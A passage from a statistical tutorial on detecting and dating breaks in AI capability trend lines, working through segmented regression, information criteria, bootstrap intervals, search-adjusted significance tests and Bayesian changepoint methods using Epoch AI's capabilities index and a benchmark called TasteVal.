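Even ten models on each side of the break can be too few when the data are noisy. Epoch AI fitted a slope change to the training compute of all notable models since 2010 and estimated growth of 5.6-fold per year after the break, with a 90% interval from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold. The interval for the break date reached October 2023, seven months before the data ended, and a line fitted to a few months of scattered models can have almost any slope. Stricter trimming avoids such results but makes recent breaks impossible to find.

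### Muggeo's iterative method

Muggeo's *segmented*, a package for the statistical language R, finds the break date without a grid. It starts from a guess and adds one more term to the regression, which allows a gap between the two parts of the line at the guessed date. It then updates the guess:

new τ = old τ + (gap / change in slope).

With a single break, this amounts to fitting a separate line on each side of the guessed break, then moving the break to where the lines cross. The program repeats this step until the gap between the lines at the break is close to zero. Each step needs only one regression, so the method stays fast with several breaks. It also estimates the uncertainty of both the date and the slopes.

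On the 17 records, the basic update fails even if it starts from the best date. A line through the six models before 8 April 2024 climbs 9.0 points a year and a line through the eleven later ones climbs 15.9, but they cross on 20 July. Splitting the series at that date and refitting moves the crossing to 20 October 2023. Splitting it there gives nearly parallel lines, climbing 14.6 and 16.0 points a year, that don't cross until 2034.

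Muggeo describes a milder version of the problem in plant growth data, where the algorithm alternated between two nearly equal solutions without settling. He recommends trying several starting guesses, taking smaller steps, and treating a large remaining gap as a sign that a bent line may be the wrong description. The software now also restarts from resampled data, which helps it escape local minima. For one break in a couple of dozen models, though, a grid search takes almost no time and shows the whole RSS curve, including how flat it is near the minimum.

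### Whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters

The bent line reduced the RSS by 42%, but it has two parameters that the straight line lacks, the change in slope and the break date. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) charge for such additions. For least-squares fits, leaving out constants that are the same for both lines,

AIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + 2*k*

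BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* × ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of models, *k* the number of parameters, and ln the natural logarithm. Lower is better. With 17 models, ln *n* is 2.83, so BIC charges more per parameter than AIC does.

Epoch AI counted two parameters for the straight line (*a* and *b*) and four for the bent one (*a*, *b*, *c* and τ). For the straight line, 17 × ln(236.8 / 17) = 44.8, and adding 4 gives an AIC of 48.8. For the bent line, 17 × ln(138.2 / 17) = 35.6, and adding 8 gives a lower AIC of 43.6. The bent line also has the lower BIC, at 47.0 compared with 50.4.

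The AIC difference of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of *e*^(5.2/2), or 13.5. Epoch AI reports this ratio and a Bayes factor of 5.7 derived from BIC. Both sound like fairly strong evidence.

But AIC is an approximation for large samples, and in small ones it is too lenient towards extra parameters. A corrected version, AICc, adds a further penalty:

AICc = AIC + 2*K*(*K* + 1) / (*n* − *K* − 1).

*K* includes the variance of the errors, which the fit also has to estimate but Epoch AI left out. Leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison in ordinary AIC, because it lowers both scores by 2, but it does in AICc, where the correction grows faster than the number of parameters. The correction is 24/13, or 1.8, for the straight line (*K* = 3) and 60/11, or 5.5, for the bent line (*K* = 5). Switching from AIC to AICc therefore reduces the bent line's advantage from 5.2 to about 1.6, and the evidence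 ratio from 13.5 to about 2.2. Without counting the variance, the AICc advantage would be 2.7.

A break date may also deserve a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter, since the search can choose the date that best fits the noise. The National Cancer Institute's *V 5.0*, the release notes for a new version of Joinpoint, describes a stricter score called BIC3, which counts each break as three parameters instead of two. In simulations, BIC3 performed much like Joinpoint's earlier, slower permutation test, while ordinary BIC did better when the slope changes were small. Joinpoint now defaults to a weighted average of BIC and BIC3, with weights that depend on the data.

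| Score | Straight line | Bent line | Advantage of bent line | Fall in RSS needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 5.2 | 21% |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 3.5 | 28% |
| AICc | 52.6 | 51.1 | 1.6 | 36% |
| BIC3 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 39% |

The advantages come from unrounded scores. The last column gives the fall in RSS at which the two lines would tie. The actual fall of 42% is enough under all four scores, but barely enough under the two strictest. The bent line still describes these 17 models better, though by much less than the published evidence ratio implies. None of the four scores is a p-value, which requires a separate test.

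The formulas assume that errors are independent and have the same typical size throughout. Errors in a record series aren't independent, and in these 17 records they also differ in size. The six models before the break typically lie 4.3 points from the bent line, compared with 1.6 points for the eleven after it. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three-quarters of the remaining RSS.

Cross-validation is a check that relies less on these formulas. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits both lines to the rest, and compares how well they predict the part set aside. Epoch AI did this in its analysis of training compute, setting aside a tenth of the models at a time. For Google DeepMind's largest models, adding a slope change improved BIC by 26 points, far more than in the capability series. But it also raised the average squared prediction error slightly, from 1.37 to 1.42, and Epoch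 AI kept the straight line.

### How precisely the data fix the date

An interval for the break date should show how much the best-fitting date could change if chance had produced a slightly different set of models. The bootstrap imitates this by randomly drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. A resample of 17 models contains only about 11 different ones on average. Repeating the whole fit on many resamples gives a range of break dates and slopes.

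Epoch AI also selected the record-setters afresh each time. If a resample happened to leave out the GPT-4 of March 2023, for example, the June 2023 version, with a lower score of 121.85, could become a record. The 90% intervals were:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
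| Slope ratio | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the break date spans 17 months, from three days after GPT-4's release to less than a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Most of the interval falls well before those models, although Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. A slope ratio of 1.3 would be a modest acceleration, while 3.1 would mean that the speed of progress had about tripled.

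Epoch AI found a similar pattern in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster after October 2024. That date lies outside the interval for the capability index's break, but the date of the time-horizon break is also uncertain.

Hansen shows why a slope change is hard to date even when it is real. The two parts of the line are close together near the break, so moving the break changes the fit very little. In Epoch AI's series, a delay of one month would lower the later line by only about 0.6 points if nothing else changed, less than the typical uncertainty of a single score. A jump is much easier to date because the level changes at once. In large samples, halving the error in the date takes about four times as much data for a slope change and twice as much for a jump. In Hansen's own example, 218 years of data left a 90% interval of 31% to 70% for the critical debt level, and 70% was the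 highest value the search allowed. An interval that stops at the edge of the trimmed range may understate the uncertainty.

The method used to calculate the interval matters too. Muggeo (2024), in *Package ‘segmented’*, warns that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is reliable only when the kink is clear-cut. In Hansen's simulations, 90% intervals of this type contained the true break in only 67% to 75% of cases. Percentile bootstrap intervals, the type Epoch AI reports, were wider than necessary when the slope change was small, containing the true value in up to 99% of cases. Hansen resampled the errors instead of whole models, so the comparison with Epoch AI's method is only approximate.

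Hansen recommends an interval based on the RSS curve itself. It includes every date whose RSS is not too far above the minimum:

*n* × (RSS at that date − lowest RSS) / lowest RSS ≤ 2.7.

The limit of 2.7 gives a 90% interval in large samples. For the 17 records, it allows the RSS to be up to 16% above its minimum, so the break could fall anywhere from mid-November 2023 to about 20 September 2024. This interval is ten months long instead of 17 months, but it is probably too narrow, because the proper limit is higher in small samples. Hansen's bootstrap gave a limit of 3.3 for his own data. If there was a break, both methods are consistent with a date between late 2023 and the summer of 2024, and they differ mainly on whether it could have come earlier in 2023.

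More data can show that a trend changed but still leave the date uncertain. Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute slowed around January 2018. Even with two outlying Go-playing systems excluded, allowing the slope to change improved BIC by 21 points, six times the improvement in the capability series. The interval for the date still ran from October 2016 to August 2019, and Epoch AI's text and appendix differ on whether it is an 80% or a 90% interval.

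All these intervals assume that a break exists. The fitting procedure places a break in every resample, so it returns a date and a slope ratio even for a series whose slope never changed. Epoch AI therefore also compared the two lines in 2,000 resamples of the 17 records. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%.

These figures are not the probability that the trend really changed, because every resample comes from the same 17 models. If the slow year after GPT-4 was partly bad luck or measurement error, most resamples contain the same distortion. This evidence can be weak. In Epoch AI's training-compute analysis of all notable models, BIC favoured the straight line by 6 points, yet the line with a slope change still won in 42% of resamples.

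## Testing a break whose date was found by searching

AIC, BIC and the bootstrap don't give a p-value for the slope change. A p-value is easy to calculate if the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data, but takes more work if the date was found by searching. For Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models, allowing for the search raises the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.04, and allowing for dependent errors probably raises it further.

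### When the date comes first

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known break date in 1960. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, presents it as a comparison of two fits:

F = [(RSS without break − RSS with break) / *k*] / [RSS with break / (*n* − *m*)].

Here *n* is the number of models, *k* is the number of parameters the break adds, and *m* is the total number in the fit with the break. The numerator is the fall in RSS per added parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. Without a break the two are about equal on average, so F is usually near 1.

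For a hinge at 8 April 2024 in the 17-model series, *k* is 1 and *m* is 3. The RSS falls by 98.6, from 236.8 to 138.2, so F = 98.6 / (138.2 / 14) = 10.0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F in a series without a break follows an F distribution with 1 and 14 degrees of freedom (*k* and *n* − *m*), and exceeds 10.0 in 0.7% of such series.

Chow's own version fits a separate line on each side of the date, so it also allows a jump. With *k* = 2 and *m* = 4, F falls to 4.9 and the p-value rises to 0.026, because allowing a jump adds a parameter but hardly improves the fit at this date.

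The assumption of equal noise is doubtful here, since the six models before April 2024 lie much further from the line than the eleven after that date. Hansen recommends replacing F with a Wald statistic, which can use a separate noise estimate for each side of the break. But the estimate for the earlier side is rough because it is based on only six models.

The next table applies the hinge version to the seven dates whose RSS the previous section listed.

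| Break date | F | p-value if named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 19 Sep 2023 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | 9.5 | 0.008 |
| 8 Apr 2024 | 10.0 | 0.007 |
| 24 May 2024 | 9.5 | 0.008 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | 4.3 | 0.06 |

OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Somebody who had predicted, before seeing any scores, that these models would change the trend could fairly report a p-value of 0.02. Nobody predicted a break on 8 April, which is in the table because it fits best.

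The date of a famous event may not count as fixed in advance, because the data may have influenced the choice of event. Economists often treat the 1974 oil shock as the natural place to test for a slowdown in growth, partly because growth visibly slowed afterwards.

### What the search does to the p-value

Climate researchers often face this problem because weather stations are moved and their instruments are replaced. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical US station has about six such changes per century, half of which shift the average reading. Station records document some of these changes, but researchers have to search the data for the rest.

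ETCCDI's *RHTest (0.9)*, the manual for a program that checks such records, gives an example from a January series with 38 yearly values, where the largest F was 6.6, for a shift after 1933. The shift is significant, with a p-value of 0.015, if the station's records explain it, but not even at the 10% level if the only reason to suspect 1933 is that it gave the largest F.

Analysts who skip this adjustment find too many breaks. A climate study summarised by the British Antarctic Survey found this bias in the two-line methods researchers used at the time.

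The 5,000 dates Epoch AI tried are not independent chances of a lucky result. Moving the hinge by six hours barely changes the fit, so neighbouring dates have almost the same F. Leaving the p-value at 0.007 is too lenient, but multiplying it by 5,000 would be far too strict. The right correction depends on how much the hinges in the search range differ.

Treating the break date as one more parameter doesn't solve the problem either. The standard large-sample method compares *n* × ln(RSS without break / RSS with break), which is 9.2 for the 17 models, with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per added parameter. With two added parameters, the change in slope and the date, the p-value would be 0.010. But the method requires every parameter to have a definite value when there is no break, and the break date has none. If the slope doesn't change, a hinge at any date gives the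 same straight line. There is then no true date to find, and the search picks whichever date best fits the noise.

### Tests that allow for the search

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts calculate F for every candidate date and use the largest. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how this maximum behaves in large samples, according to a short history of these tests published by the company behind EViews, a statistics program. The result is a table of thresholds higher than those for a date fixed in advance. Hansen advises excluding the first and last 15% of observations as candidate dates. With this trimming, a break in a single parameter needs an F of about 8.7 for significance at the 5% level and 12.2 at the 1% level. For a fixed date in a large sample, the 5% threshold is 3.8.

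The April 2024 break passes the first threshold but fails the second. However, the table assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their typical level and spread stay the same over time. In a trend line, the explanatory variable is the date, which only increases. The table also assumes a large sample, and this one has only 17 models.

Hansen shows that such tables can mislead even with far more data. He looked for a break in a seven-parameter forecasting equation for US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The statistic was 27, and Andrews's table gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then used a fixed-regressor bootstrap, which keeps the explanatory variables as they are, replaces the outcomes with random noise, and repeats the search. The p-value rose to 0.106. He concludes that the standard test finds breaks far too often in small samples. He had introduced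 this bootstrap in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* because a shift in the explanatory variables alone can make the usual thresholds inaccurate.

O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, identified slowly changing explanatory variables and noise of varying size as two more causes of poor performance. The tables of thresholds can also contain errors. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected his thresholds for eight parameters, which had been too low for ten years. With the old thresholds, tests at the nominal 5% level found breaks in 8.4% of series that had none.

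**Davies's test.** The statistician Robert Davies found an upper limit for the p-value that can be calculated without a table. As the candidate date moves from the start of the range to the end, a test statistic that ever exceeds a given level must either start above it or rise past it later. The p-value therefore can't be larger than the probability that the statistic starts above the level plus the expected number of times it rises past it.

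For a hinge added to a straight line, with independent normal errors of unknown but equal size, this gives

p ≤ nominal p + (*L* / π) × (RSS with break / RSS without break)^((*n* − 4) / 2).

*L* measures how much the hinge changes shape as its date moves through the range. It is calculated by removing the best straight line from each hinge, finding the correlation between neighbouring hinges, converting each correlation to an angle in radians, and adding up the angles. For the 17 models and Epoch AI's search range, *L* is 3.66, so *L* / π is 1.17. The RSS ratio is 0.584, and raising it to the power 6.5 gives 0.030. The limit is therefore 0.007 + 1.17 × 0.030 = 0.042.

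After accounting for the search, the April 2024 break is still significant at the 5% level, but barely. The threshold for F is about 9.4, roughly twice the 4.6 needed for a date fixed in advance. If Epoch AI had decided beforehand to search only dates after GPT-4's release, *L* would have been 2.4 and the limit 0.03. Narrowing the range after seeing the best date would make the test invalid.

Dependent errors weaken the result further. In the bent-line fit, the correlation between each model's residual and the next is about 0.23. Errors correlated in this way tend to come in runs above or below the line, which can look like a bend. Roughly adjusting for this correlation reduces F to about 6 and raises the p-value to about 0.13. With only 17 models, the estimated correlation is very uncertain, and the true value could be zero or twice as large.

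Kim, Fay and Feuer developed the **joinpoint permutation test** for Joinpoint, a program for analysing trends in cancer rates. The program fits a line without a break, shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the line, and repeats the whole search on the shuffled series. The p-value is the share of shuffled series in which a bend improves the fit at least as much as in the original. The National Cancer Institute explains that shuffling should mostly remove a real bend, so few shuffled series will show as large an improvement if the bend is real.

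When more than one slope change is possible, the program runs several of these tests and makes each one stricter to limit the overall rate of false alarms. The shuffling assumes that any residual could equally have occurred in any year. Kim and colleagues extended the method to errors of unequal size and to some forms of dependence. The National Cancer Institute notes that statisticians have studied these permutation methods in smaller samples, but not the test it then used for the individual slopes.

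Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the largest-F approach to several breaks. The analyst can search for all the breaks together or one at a time. To search one at a time, the analyst first fits a single break, which usually finds one of the real ones, then splits the series there, searches each part, and re-estimates the first date. Bai and Perron's algorithm makes the joint search fast even with many breaks. But two breaks would divide 17 models into segments of only five or six, and the published thresholds, like Andrews's, don't cover a time trend.

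With a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, the analyst doesn't have to specify what kind of break to look for. In the original version, the analyst predicts each new model from a line fitted to the earlier ones and keeps a running total of the prediction errors. The total wanders around zero if there is no break and climbs steadily after a speed-up. The prediction errors are independent even when the data have a trend, as long as the underlying errors are independent and normal.

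A common variant instead keeps a running total of the residuals from one line fitted to the whole series. In the 17 records, this total is furthest from zero at o1-mini, where it is −12.3. Dividing its size by the residuals' standard deviation and the square root of 17 gives 0.75, well below the usual 5% threshold of 1.36. But that threshold is for series without a trend. Fitting a slope as well as a level keeps the total closer to zero, so 1.36 is too strict for a trend line, and the comparison is little evidence either way about a break.

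CUSUM also gives no slope ratio, and its estimate of the break date is vague. Nielsen and Whitby propose a related test based on the largest single prediction error. Its advantage over Andrews's test is that it can use the data right up to the end of the series.

The next table shows which published thresholds or formulas remain valid in the conditions typical of frontier series.

| Test | With a time trend | With dependent errors | With fewer than 20 models |
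|---|---|---|---|
| Chow, date fixed in advance | valid | invalid | valid if errors are normal and equally large |
| Largest F (Andrews's table) | invalid | needs a robust version | invalid |
| Davies, unknown error size | valid | invalid | valid if errors are normal and equally large |
| Bai and Perron | invalid | needs a robust version | invalid |
| Joinpoint permutation | valid | needs the extended version | approximately valid |
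| CUSUM of prediction errors | valid | invalid | approximately valid |
| CUSUM of residuals from one line | invalid | invalid | invalid |

### Simulating series without a break

The permutation and bootstrap methods share an approach that suits short series well. Both create many series that have no break but otherwise resemble the real one, then search each for a break in the same way as the real series.

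1. Fit one straight line to the real series and keep the residuals.
2. Create an artificial series by taking the fitted line at the real release dates and adding residuals drawn at random from step 1.
3. Run the whole search on it, with the same candidate dates, trimming and type of break, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real one.

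The slope of the line in step 2 doesn't matter, because adding any straight line to a series leaves every F unchanged. The number of repetitions affects only the precision of the estimated p-value. If the true p-value is 0.04, an estimate from 3,000 artificial series will usually be within about 0.007 of it.

The residuals must be drawn so that the artificial series contain the same kind of noise as the real one. Drawing them in random order spreads the noise evenly over time. But most of the noise in the 17 records is in the first five models, so chance produces large values of F at early candidate dates more often than such a simulation would suggest. O'Reilly and Whelan address this with a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its own date and randomly changes only its sign or size. If the errors are dependent, the analyst can draw runs of neighbouring residuals together, though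 17 models contain very few separate runs.

The shape of a record series depends partly on the selection of the highest scores, and resampling the residuals of the selected models doesn't reproduce that effect. A better simulation generates scores for all 149 models from an unbroken upward trend, with errors as large as the real ones, and then selects the record-setters before each search. It should also repeat every step of the real analysis that used the data, including informal choices such as switching from a jump to a slope change after looking at the chart.

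### TasteVal's break in December 2025

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, applied this method to a series of the same length. Each model proposes experiments, another AI system carries them out, and the score depends on how much computing time the model needs to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. A "compute multiplier" of 2 means the model matches the expert's result with half the computing time the expert used. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had 2.30.

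The trend includes seventeen frontier models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. The researchers fitted separate lines before and after every release date that left at least three models on each side. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 for the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The researchers then created 3,000 series from the residuals of a single line and repeated the scan on each. Fewer than one in a thousand of these series had a peak F that high.

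The researchers also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing time used. The scan peaked at the same date, with an F of 7.2. If they had named that date in advance, the standard F distribution would have given a p-value of about 0.008. The resampled series, which account for the search, gave 0.12, so the researchers kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

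The first break is much better supported than the April 2024 break in the capabilities index. It held up in most of the researchers' checks, including a fit with one connected line whose slope changes at the break. That fit gave a typical doubling time of 2.5 months. When they resampled tasks and runs and searched for the break again each time, it fell on 11 December in 48% of resamples and on GPT-5.4 in 20%.

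The eleven models after the break all came out within a year, and their errors are highly correlated because every model worked on the same eight tasks. Resampling the residuals one by one, however, treats those errors as independent. The quality of the final results also shows no clear break, so the finding is about how quickly models reach a good result and can't be taken as a general speed-up in research ability.

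The result also depends on the type of break the scan allows. With separate lines instead of a hinge, the 17 records in the capabilities index have their highest F, 11.2, in the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. That series can be split in 12 places with at least three models on each side, so the cautious Bonferroni correction multiplies the nominal p-value by 12, which gives 0.018. This break is stronger than the one found with the hinge, but it is a drop in level with hardly any speed-up. The two lines are the same nearly parallel ones that Muggeo's method produced at one step, and the second starts about 14 points below the first.

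### Why winning 80% of resamples is not a p-value

The bent line won in about 80% of Epoch AI's resamples on BIC and 90% on AIC. These resamples come from the real series, which includes the apparent bend, whereas a p-value requires series without a bend. The win rates therefore don't imply a 20% or 10% chance of a false alarm.

Davies's formula also gives upper limits on how often the bent line would win if there were no break, which is the missing comparison. In a series of 17 models, the bent line wins on AIC if it reduces the RSS by at least 21%, and the search finds a reduction that large in at most 33% of series without a break. To win on BIC, it must reduce the RSS by at least 28%, which happens in at most 17% of such series.

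Resampling further biases the comparison toward the bent line. AIC and BIC count all 17 models in a resample as separate observations, even though many are repeats, so the bent line's fit to a single model can count two or three times. Even resamples of a series with no break would therefore favour the bent line more often than fresh data would.

An analyst could still base a test on the 80% win rate by creating several hundred series without a break, taking 2,000 resamples of each, and calculating the share of series with a win rate of at least 80%. That share would be a p-value. Jaffe and Sherburn reported the p-value from series without a break and, separately, the share of resamples in which the break remained significant. The share of resamples was at least 91% in every check except the one that left out the two newest models, where it fell to 82%.

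### False alarms and delay

Forecasters also want to know how soon they could detect a real acceleration, and how often they would detect one that hadn't happened. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the capabilities index, studied both questions with simulated data. They created models whose capability rises steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, along with benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. They calculated test scores from these, used the scores to estimate the models' capabilities, and fitted a line with one break to the estimates for the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was large enough compared with the slope before it.

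When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. The amount of noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

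When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study, and suggest that established statistical methods could do better. In its public summary, Epoch AI said the method could "reliably" detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but left out the false-alarm rate.

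The short delay and the frequent false alarms probably both occur because their rule uses only the ratio of the slopes and does not account for its uncertainty. Shortly after a supposed break, there are few frontier models to fit, so the estimate of the second slope is very noisy and the ratio can easily exceed the threshold by chance. This would also explain why larger accelerations were detected hardly any sooner. A proper test would require a higher ratio when there are few models after the break, which would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the delay.

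The simulated data were also more favourable than the real data. The example settings have 60 models a year for ten years, and the researchers tried rates from 40 to 120 a year. Epoch AI's series had 149 models over four years, about 37 a year. The example noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the paper's capability scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the index. Records since April 2024 have a similar scatter, typically lying 1.6 points from the bent line, but earlier records typically lie 4.3 points from it. The simulation also draws each model's error independently from a bell curve. As printed, the formula adds noise only to models released before the acceleration, though this may be a misprint.

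Ho and colleagues then applied the same procedure to real models and found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so their rule would not have flagged the best-known acceleration in the index.

A detection would be only modest evidence of an acceleration. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, even a method that never missed a real doubling would be only 1 / 0.38 = 2.6 times as likely to raise an alarm when progress has accelerated as when it hasn't. Someone who gave an acceleration a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to no more than about 40% after an alarm.

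## Bayesian estimates of whether and when a trend changed

Raising the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 40% after an alarm is a simple Bayesian update. A full Bayesian analysis does this for every unknown. The analyst states how plausible each value is beforehand (the prior) and updates this with the data (the posterior). The result can be the probability that a trend changed, which a p-value does not give. But this probability depends on the priors, and 17 models are too few to outweigh them. For Epoch AI's series, defensible priors give a probability of a slope change between about 25% and 85%.

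### The model and its priors

The line is the same hinge as before, plus an error for each model. The priors on the starting level *a* and first slope *b* matter less than the others and can be very wide. A straight line has these two parameters as well, so the effect of their priors cancels when the analyst compares it with the hinge.

The simplest prior on the number of breaks allows zero or one, with a stated probability for each. Priors that allow any number of breaks can be less neutral than they look. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi, 2015) describes an "objective" option that makes every possible number of breaks equally likely. A series of 17 models has 16 gaps where a break could fall, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 16 breaks, and "no break" would have a prior probability of only 1 in 17.

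A flat prior on the break date makes every day in the search range equally likely. Some methods instead give every gap between neighbouring models the same probability, which puts more probability on periods with many releases. The twelve weeks from Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 1.5 Pro contain three of the 16 gaps, so they would get 19% of the prior probability, compared with 6% under the flat prior.

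**The slope change.** A natural prior for *c* is a bell curve around zero, whose width expresses how large a change the analyst expects.

The posterior gives the probability that the trend broke at all and, separately, the probability of each possible break date if it did. These date probabilities add up to 100% even for a series whose slope never changed, so a sharp peak at one date is not evidence of a break.

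### Three methods and the data they suit

*A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point* (Smith, 1975) bases its analysis on the posterior probability of each possible break date. When several slopes and noise levels are unknown, calculating these probabilities requires difficult integrals. *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems* (Carlin, Gelfand and Smith, 1992) avoids these integrals by using the Gibbs sampler, which draws a random value for each unknown in turn, given the current values of all the others, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The share of cycles in which the break falls at a given date estimates that date's posterior probability.

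Carlin and colleagues applied their method to a regression line that changes. SAS's *The MCMC Procedure* describes the data as 29 measurements of the height of a stagnant surface layer at various rates of water flow. They are unevenly spaced, with several measurements at the same flow rate, so they resemble a frontier series in size and layout. Carlin and colleagues did not require the two lines to meet. MultiBUGS's *Stagnant*, a worked example for a statistics program, adds that requirement and shows how the sampler can fail. Two runs with different starting values never reached the same answer, probably because the sampler can hardly move the break and the level of the line there separately. The suggested remedy is to let the break fall anywhere in a continuous range instead of only at a data point.

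Barry and Hartigan's 1993 method, which Erdman and Emerson (2007) describe in *bcp*, allows an unknown number of breaks. It divides the series into blocks, each with its own average, and assumes the same chance *p* of a break at every position. A sampler goes through the positions one by one, adding or removing a break according to how well the resulting blocks fit. It outputs the probability of a break at each position, which can reveal uncertain regions that a single best set of dates would hide.

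In the standard settings, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, which gives a series of 17 models a 71% chance of at least one break before the analyst has seen any scores. The bigger problem for frontier models is that the method assumes a constant average within each block, so it would cut a steadily rising line into steps. *Multiple change-point analysis for linear regression models* (Loschi, Pontel and Cruz, 2010) extended the approach to sloping lines, but 17 models can support few separate segments.

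*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for data that arrive one at a time. It tracks the run length, the number of measurements since the last break. With each new measurement, the run either grows by one or restarts from zero. The algorithm combines the prior chance of a restart, called the hazard, with how well each possible run would have predicted the new value.

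Suppose the hazard, the prior probability of a break at each new model, is 5%, and a new model's score is eight times as probable after a restart as under the old trend. The probability of a break at that model is then 0.05 × 8 / (0.05 × 8 + 0.95) = 30%, so this one surprising release does not make a break likely.

Adams and MacKay's examples include 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, with a break expected every 250 measurements. Frontier series are far shorter. They are also unevenly spaced, so the hazard, or probability of a break, should depend on the time between releases. Adams and MacKay's method also assumes that values on either side of a break are independent, whereas the second part of a bent line starts where the first part ends. If adapted to these differences, the method could help monitor new releases.

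For 15 to 30 unevenly spaced models, the regression with at most one break is the best choice. It uses the actual release dates, allows for a trend, and has few unknowns. A computer can evaluate every possible break date on a grid, so the analyst doesn't need a sampler.

### When the trend changed, if it did

Assume for now that the slope of the capabilities index changed exactly once. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the likelihood of a line (how probable it makes the observed scores) is proportional to

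σ^(−*n*) × *e*^(−RSS / 2σ²).

This is highest when σ² = RSS / *n*, where it is proportional to RSS^(−*n*/2). With a flat prior on the date, the relative support for two dates is therefore roughly the ratio of their RSS values raised to the power *n*/2. The RSS is 138.2 for a break on 8 April 2024 and 221.1 for a break on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT:

(221.1 / 138.2)^8.5 = 54.

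A break in April 2024 is favored over one in 2022 by about 54 to 1 when each date is assessed with its best-fitting slopes and noise level. A full Bayesian calculation instead averages over all the values the prior allows. If the prior on the slope change has a standard deviation of about 10 points a year, the ratio falls to 16 to 1. It falls because few models came out before ChatGPT, so the first slope is poorly determined and a wide range of slope changes in 2022 fits almost as well as the best one.

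The next table adds up the probabilities by year.

| Period | Flat prior | Posterior, best slopes for each date | Posterior, averaged over slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 9 January | 27% | 2% | 7% |
| 2023 | 27% | 17% | 20% |
| 2024 | 28% | 77% | 65% |
| 2025, to 31 August | 18% | 4% | 8% |

Both posteriors have their midpoint in April 2024. The 90% interval runs from July 2023 to November 2024 with the best slopes, and from August 2022 to March 2025 with averaging. The second interval is wide partly because its prior includes very small slope changes, which could have happened at almost any date without visibly affecting the data.

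For a break on 8 April 2024, the posterior estimate of the slope change is 6.8 points a year, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 10.6. This is slightly lower than the least-squares estimate of 7.1 because the prior pulls it towards zero.

### Whether the trend changed at all

The 54 to 1 compares two dates for a break and says nothing about a line without one. For that comparison, the analyst needs a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there was a break divided by their probability if there wasn't. It multiplies the prior odds:

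posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Epoch AI obtained its Bayes factor of 5.7 from BIC, using the approximation that the probability of the data under a model is proportional to *e*^(−BIC/2). The bent line's BIC is lower by 3.5, and *e*^(3.5/2) is about 5.7. Written out in full, the calculation is

(236.8 / 138.2)^8.5 / 17 = 98 / 17 = 5.7.

The best-fitting bent line makes the data 98 times as probable as the best-fitting straight line does. BIC then divides this ratio by the square root of 17 for each of the bent line's two extra parameters.

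If a break and no break were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a break is now 5.7 / 6.7 = 85%. If the prior odds of a break were 1 to 5, the posterior odds are 5.7 to 5, a probability of 53%. Prior odds of 1 to 5 would suit someone who thinks most four-year periods have no lasting change in slope.

Li and colleagues warn that the BIC approximation often works poorly in small samples. Simulations described in the National Cancer Institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* showed that BIC tends to select too many breaks for connected lines like these. BIC3, a stricter score that counts each break as three parameters, divides the Bayes factor by another √17, leaving only 1.4.

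The analyst can avoid the approximation by choosing a prior for the slope change and calculating the average directly. For a given break date,

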